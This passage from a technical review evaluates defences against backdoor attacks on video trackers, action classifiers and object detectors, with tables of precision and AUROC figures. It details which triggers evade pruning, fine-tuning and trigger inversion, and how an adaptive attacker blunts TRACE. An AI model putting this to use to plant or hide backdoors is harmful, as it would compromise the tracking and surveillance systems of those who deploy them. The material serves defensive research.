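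Some defences don't depend on the model having classes. *Pruning* removes the units that respond least to clean data, assuming the backdoor uses units that are inactive on normal inputs. But FSBA trains the tracker's whole feature extractor to respond differently to the trigger, so the response need not be confined to inactive units. *Fine-tuning* tries to remove the backdoor by training the network further on clean data. That data contains no triggers, so the training never directly penalises the wrong response.

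*Preprocessing* alters each frame so that the trigger no longer matches the pattern from training. Li and colleagues point out that preprocessing for a tracker must not move the objects, which rules out simply cropping or shifting frames at random. A defender could mirror the whole video and then mirror the boxes back, but neither Li and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested this.

### Tests on FSBA

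Li and colleagues tested five defences on SiamFC++ and OTB100, with the trigger in the first frame only.

Changing the hue, contrast, brightness or saturation of every test frame left precision on triggered video below 40 per cent even at the strongest setting, compared with 25.52 per cent without a defence. Adding random noise to the frames left it below 30 per cent at every noise level.

Fine-tuning used clean samples equal to 5 or 10 per cent of a dataset, either the tracker's own training data or GOT-10k, and ran for 20 epochs. It raised precision on triggered video more than the colour changes did. The gap between clean and triggered video was still more than 40 points in every case, compared with 58 before fine-tuning and about 3.5 for a benign tracker.

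The fine-tuning used the same settings as the last ten epochs of normal training, when the code updates some of the feature extractor's layers. The backdoor survived even though the defence could change those layers. Li and colleagues did not report results for a higher learning rate or for fine-tuning all the layers, either of which might have removed more of the backdoor.

Pruning damaged the tracker more than it weakened the backdoor. Li and colleagues removed the channels in the last layers of the feature extractor that responded least to clean images. The table gives precision in per cent.

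| Channels removed | Clean video | Triggered video |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.01 | 25.52 |
| 5% | 51.04 | 26.70 |
| 10% | 50.97 | 27.40 |
| 15% | 50.19 | 27.42 |
| 20% | 50.40 | 29.04 |
| 25% | 46.23 | 25.29 |
| 30% | 43.31 | 21.69 |

Removing the first 5 per cent of channels lowered performance on clean video by 33 points, and removing the next 15 per cent had almost no further effect. This tracker clearly uses channels that respond weakly on average. One possible reason is that it has to tell apart objects of any kind, so a channel that rarely responds may still be essential for some of them.

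A smaller gap between a tracker's performance on clean and triggered video doesn't necessarily mean that a defence has worked. Pruning 5 per cent of the channels cut the gap from 58 to 24 points, almost entirely because the tracker got worse on clean video. Defenders often fine-tune a network after pruning to restore its accuracy, but Li and colleagues don't describe doing so. Their test therefore rules out pruning alone and leaves open whether pruning followed by fine-tuning would work.

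The fifth defence, *mode connectivity repair*, takes two trained models with the same architecture and uses clean data to train a curve between their weights. Each point on the curve gives the weights of a new model. A model from halfway along should still perform the normal task, which the clean data reinforces, but lose the backdoor. Li and colleagues trained a second backdoored tracker from a different random start to use as one end of the curve.

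With 5 per cent of the clean data, the halfway model had a precision of 82.00 per cent on clean video and 17.27 per cent on triggered video. With 10 per cent of the data, the figures were 84.11 and 22.05 per cent. Both models did worse on triggered video than the original model, so the repair did not help. Li and colleagues suspect that tracking is too complex for a repair that works on individual frames. Alternatively, the models at the two ends of the curve may have learned such similar responses to the trigger that the models between them kept the backdoor.

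They left out methods that only detect a backdoor, because detection doesn't make the model more robust. Detection would still be useful without a repair, because a buyer who found a backdoor could reject the tracker.

### Tests on BadTrack

Huang and colleagues tested similar defences on the clean-label version of BadTrack, mostly with SiamRPN++ on VOT2018. Their measure was expected average overlap.

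Changing the hue or saturation, or adding noise, lowered the score on both clean and triggered video. Changing the brightness or contrast didn't restore the score on triggered video either. Pruning OSTrack by switching off up to 132 of its least important attention heads slightly improved performance on triggered video while reducing it on clean video, but performance on triggered video never came close to normal.

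Fine-tuning on 5 per cent of the clean training data had a larger effect. After 20 epochs, it had raised the overlap on triggered video from 0.075 to about 0.2. A benign tracker scores 0.334 on the same video, so fine-tuning recovered nearly half of the overlap lost to the backdoor. Huang and colleagues conclude that BadTrack is robust to fine-tuning. That is fair if the defender needs to restore normal tracking, but fine-tuning did make the attack much weaker.

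Even fine-tuning on all the clean data for 20 epochs didn't fully restore the tracker's score on triggered video, and it lowered the score on clean video because the tracker began to overfit. This result is more useful for understanding backdoors than for defending against them, because 20 epochs on the full dataset is as much training as SiamRPN++ originally received. A defender with that much clean data could train a new tracker instead.

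The clean-label version of BadTrack hides its trigger in the background of the training frames, so Huang and colleagues also suggest mixing, combining or regenerating those backgrounds before training. They did not test this, and they warn that the tracker needs realistic backgrounds to learn from. The defence would probably fail against the clean-label attack by Gu and colleagues, which puts the trigger on the object.

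A simpler check would search the training frames for a small recurring pattern such as BadTrack's chessboard, and it would need no labels. Huang and colleagues didn't test any defence that inspects the training data, so their results don't show whether a careful data check would catch the attack.

### Frame-by-frame defences and triggers spread over time

*Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack against Video Based Action Recognition* compares its Fourier trigger, which makes very faint changes across the frames of a clip, with five image triggers that the attacker adds to each frame separately. All the tests used the SlowFast network and the UCF-101 dataset. Action classifiers assign clips to classes, so defences built for image classifiers can run on them with little adaptation.

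The next table shows results for four detection methods. Neural Cleanse, PT-RED and TABOR use trigger inversion. Their columns give the anomaly index of the true target class, and a value above 2 counts as a detection. The STRIP column gives the share of triggered clips that STRIP caught at a false positive rate of 15 per cent.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | TABOR | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
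| Fourier | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 25.7% |
| BadNets (patch) | 134.1 | 13.5 | 7.2 | 93.5% |
| Blend (overlay) | 173.1 | 9.6 | 18.7 | 96.8% |
| SIG (stripes) | 269.2 | 2.3 | 15.5 | 98.8% |
| WaNet (warping) | 166.7 | 23.5 | 120.6 | 24.5% |
| FTrojan (frequencies) | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 24.9% |

The Fourier trigger is the only one that evades all three inversion methods. Li, Wang and colleagues write that these methods detect every other attack, but FTrojan's score of 1.9 with TABOR is also below the threshold. To save computing time, the researchers reconstructed triggers for only ten of the 101 classes, so each index compares one class with nine others.

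STRIP seems to do poorly on faint triggers in general, whether or not they span several frames. It misses WaNet and FTrojan, which work in each frame separately, about as often as it misses the Fourier trigger, and all three change the picture only slightly.

The next table shows the percentage of attacks that succeed after each of three attempts to remove the backdoor. Fine-pruning removed 10 per cent of the neurons in one layer. *Neural attention distillation* fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data and trains the original to imitate the copy's internal attention. In the last column, the defender adds the reconstructed triggers to correctly labelled clips and retrains the model on them.

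| Trigger | No defence | Fine-pruning | Attention distillation | Retraining on reconstructed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 97.9 | 86.8 | 86.1 | 97.9 |
| BadNets | 98.6 | 61.7 | 98.3 | 49.3 |
| Blend | 99.4 | 92.9 | 99.9 | 84.9 |
| SIG | 99.9 | 96.8 | 99.9 | 22.9 |
| WaNet | 95.3 | 89.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| FTrojan | 83.4 | 8.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Retraining on reconstructed triggers had no effect on the Fourier attack, which fits the failure of trigger inversion. Against the other two defences, Blend and SIG survived better than the Fourier trigger, even though both put the same pattern in every frame. Spreading a trigger over time therefore helped it against inversion, but these results show no general advantage over an ordinary overlay.

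Li, Wang and colleagues say their attack resists these defences because of the correlation between frames. An ordinary trigger is complete in every frame, so a defence can find it by examining frames one at a time. Their trigger consists of small changes across frames that form the full pattern only when combined.

Suppose the pixel in the earlier example, which the trigger changes by +2, 0, −2 and 0 grey levels in a repeating cycle, also has random noise with a standard deviation of 4. In a single frame, the change is at most half as large as the noise. Over 32 frames, a model that has learned the cycle can flip the sign of the negative changes and add up all 16 nonzero ones to get 32 grey levels, while the noise adds up to only about 4 × √16 = 16. The signal is then twice as large as the noise, but a defence that handles each frame separately misses this gain because it never computes the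 sum.

However, a 224 × 224 frame has about 50,000 pixels over which a faint pattern can add up in the same way. A defender who knew what to look for might therefore still find the Fourier trigger's spatial patterns in single frames. Most of the trigger's energy is in the first three and last two frames of each clip, so another defence to test, which would take little compute, is to replace those frames with copies of their neighbours.

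Activation clustering caught none of the poisoned clips for four of the six triggers, including the Fourier one, but this is weak evidence about video backdoors. The method treats the smaller of two clusters as poisoned, and in this test the mislabelled clips far outnumbered the genuine ones in the target class. It would probably do better against an attacker who poisoned fewer clips.

The other defence is *decoupled training*, which first trains most of the network without labels so that false labels can't shape its features. Li, Wang and colleagues shortened the procedure to save computing time and left out its final stage. Accuracy on clean clips fell from about 80 per cent to between 22 and 47 per cent, so the model had barely learned its normal task.

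They did not test UNICORN, a method that searches for both the trigger and the kind of transformation that hides it, because it needs too much computation on video. They add that even a defender who knew about the Fourier transform would face an infinite range of possible frequencies. The range is finite for a clip of fixed size, but searching every combination would still take a lot of computation.

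### Defences made for object detectors

The tests of defences against FSBA, BadTrack and the Fourier trigger all come from the groups that designed the attacks. They had little reason to tune the defences, and most of their tests use one model and one dataset. Work on object detectors is a useful comparison because defenders ran the tests, though they had a motive to make older defences look weak.

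In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced a defence called TRACE and compared it with five others. They trained detectors with seven kinds of backdoor. Some make objects vanish, and others create false objects or change an object's class. The table gives the average area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for YOLOv5 on the COCO dataset. AUROC is the chance that a defence gives a random triggered image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

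| Defence | Designed for | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE | detectors | 0.90 |
| Detector Cleanse | detectors | 0.66 |
| TeCo | classifiers | 0.58 |
| FreqDetector | classifiers | 0.55 |
| STRIP | classifiers | 0.54 |
| SCALE-UP | classifiers | 0.47 |

All four classifier defences perform about as well as guessing on detectors, even with still images. TeCo and SCALE-UP alter all the pixels of an image uniformly and check whether the prediction stays the same. In a classifier's input, the object usually fills much of the picture, whereas a detector's input contains several small objects and a large background. Zhang and colleagues argue that a uniform change can't separate the effects of the objects from those of the background. If the trigger makes the detector miss an object, there is also no prediction for that object to compare.

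Detector Cleanse adapts STRIP to object detectors. It overlays pieces of clean images on each detected object and measures the uncertainty of the new prediction. It needs only the detector's outputs and some clean data, but Zhang and colleagues say it also assumes that the defender knows how the attack works.

Django and ODSCAN use trigger inversion to decide whether a detector has a backdoor. The method applies because detectors have classes, but the search must also cover many possible boxes. Django gives more weight to the boxes that seem most vulnerable, and ODSCAN narrows the search using observations about detector backdoors. Zhang and colleagues note that both need the detector's weights and training data, which a buyer may not have.

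Zhang (2024), in *Towards Robust Object Detection*, tries to remove backdoors from detectors such as Faster R-CNN by comparing two of their modules. One proposes regions that may contain an object, and the other classifies them. In a backdoored detector, the first may correctly propose a region with a pedestrian while the second fails to recognise the pedestrian. The defender finds the module most responsible for the disagreement, resets its weights and fine-tunes the whole detector on a small set of clean, labelled images.

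Zhang reports that the method improved the backdoor removal rate by 90 per cent over ordinary fine-tuning and reduced accuracy on clean images by less than 4 per cent. The method targets attacks that make objects disappear, and was evaluated on four detectors with the same two-module design. It needs both modules, so a single-stage detector such as YOLO would require a different comparison.

The idea could carry over to some trackers, since a Siamese tracker has separate branches for classification and for predicting the box. BOBA, the label-flipping attack, changed the classification branch of SiamFC++ and left the others almost untouched, so comparing the branches might reveal it. FSBA is harder to handle because it corrupts the features that every branch uses. The branches could then fail together, and the feature extractor, which takes the most training to rebuild, would need to be reset.

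### How TRACE works

TRACE needs only the detector's outputs and some public images, not its weights or training data. It makes two checks on each incoming image.

TRACE's first test is for false objects. It blends the image with various backgrounds, such as a fire or a forest, and records the detector's confidence in each object. Confidence in a real object usually varies with the background, because detectors also rely on an object's surroundings, but confidence in a trigger mistaken for a person hardly changes. Confidence in some real objects, such as stop signs, is just as stable, so TRACE first compares each object with reference pictures of its class and excludes any that look genuine.

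The second check looks for triggers that make objects vanish. TRACE pastes a stop sign at many positions in the image. On a clean image, the detector recognises the sign almost anywhere. Near a trigger of this kind, its confidence drops sharply, then recovers when the sign covers the trigger. TRACE combines the two checks into one score,

$$\text{score}(x) = \sigma(V_F) - \sigma(V_B),$$

where $V_F$ measures how much the detections vary as the sign moves, $V_B$ is the lowest variance in confidence among the objects when the background changes, and $\sigma$ is a function that compresses each value into the range from 0 to 1. A high score means that the image probably contains a trigger.

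TRACE also worked on other detectors, with an average AUROC of 0.82 for DETR and 0.85 for Faster R-CNN on COCO. Like COCO, its other test sets, PASCAL VOC and a collection of synthetic traffic signs, contain still images.

TRACE performs worse against an attacker who knows about it and controls the training. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss that makes triggered images behave more like clean ones in both checks. For an attack that makes objects vanish, a stronger penalty lowered TRACE's AUROC from 0.851 to 0.576 and the attack's success rate from 89.3 to 75.2 per cent. They treat the lower success rate as evidence that TRACE is robust, but an attacker might accept it to avoid detection.

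In video, a trigger with a 75 per cent success rate can be enough to keep its wearer from being tracked. If the trigger fails at random, a tracker using the six-detection rule from the multi-object examples would take 5,460 frames on average to start a track on someone who enters the scene wearing it. That is about three minutes at 30 frames per second, and a person could cross the camera's view in much less time.

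The amount of computation is another obstacle. With the recommended settings, TRACE uses 30 backgrounds and repeats the stop-sign step 50 times, so each image needs about 80 extra detector runs if each repetition takes one run. At 25 frames per second, that is 2,000 runs per second. Checking one frame per second would take less computation, but it could miss a trigger that appears for only two or three frames, which was long enough for the tracker hijacking by Jia and colleagues.

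### A tracking defence for a different threat

*Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence designed for trackers, but against adversarial noise rather than backdoors. A small network called AADN cleans the template, the search region or both before they reach the tracker. It takes about 5 milliseconds per frame and works without retraining the tracker.

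AADN trains on noisy search regions. At each step, the training code adds random noise $\delta^g$ to a region $x$, computes the tracking loss $L$ and makes the noise more harmful:

$$\delta^{adv} = \delta^g + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

AADN then learns to restore the correct tracking result from $x + \delta^{adv}$. The limit $\epsilon$ is 2.5/255, or 2.5 grey levels. The loss covers both target classification and box position, so the network learns to protect both branches. In one test on VOT2018, AADN more than doubled the expected average overlap of a tracker under attack.

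There is little reason to expect AADN to protect as well against a printed chessboard. It learns to remove faint noise, whereas a chessboard differs from its surroundings by far more than 2.5 grey levels. The training noise also follows the gradients of the tracker's loss, while the attacker chooses a backdoor trigger in advance. To handle backdoors, AADN would probably need examples of triggers, which the defender doesn't have. Still, Wu and colleagues show that a filter in front of the tracker can be fast enough for live video.

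### Using time as a check

Huang and colleagues suggest that a tracker could use information from earlier frames to resist a trigger that doesn't change over time. A simple defence of this kind would raise an alarm when the box jumps or changes size abruptly. This might catch many of BadTrack's failures, in which the box leaves the target. It would be less useful against an attacker who moves the box slowly along a plausible path. Tracker hijacking is even harder to catch this way, because the attacker chooses the largest shift that the tracker's motion check accepts.

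A defender could also run the tracker backwards. After 50 frames, the defender would use the current box as a new template, play the video in reverse and check whether the tracker returns to the object marked in the first frame. If the tracker had switched to another car, it would probably follow that car back to a different starting point. But an ordinary mistake, such as confusing two similar cars, would have the same result, so the check would reveal a tracking failure without identifying its cause. It would also roughly double the computation.

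TRACE's first check could take less computation on video, since a moving object passes in front of different backgrounds without any need to blend them in. A detector's confidence in a real pedestrian should vary as the scene changes, while its confidence in a trigger might stay unusually steady. The still-image results make this plausible. However, distance, blur and lighting also change from frame to frame, and these changes could affect confidence in a printed trigger as much as in a pedestrian.

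Huang and colleagues consider *online updating*, where the tracker keeps adjusting its model of the target while tracking, the most promising defence. Their evidence is that the tracker DiMP resists backdoor attacks, but this resistance may instead come from how DiMP crops its training frames.

Updating also depends on the tracker's own boxes, so if the trigger has already moved the box onto another object, each update fits the tracker more closely to the wrong object. Adversarial tests on SAM2.1, which stores new frames as it tracks, suggest that updating may not help against an attack through the first frame either.
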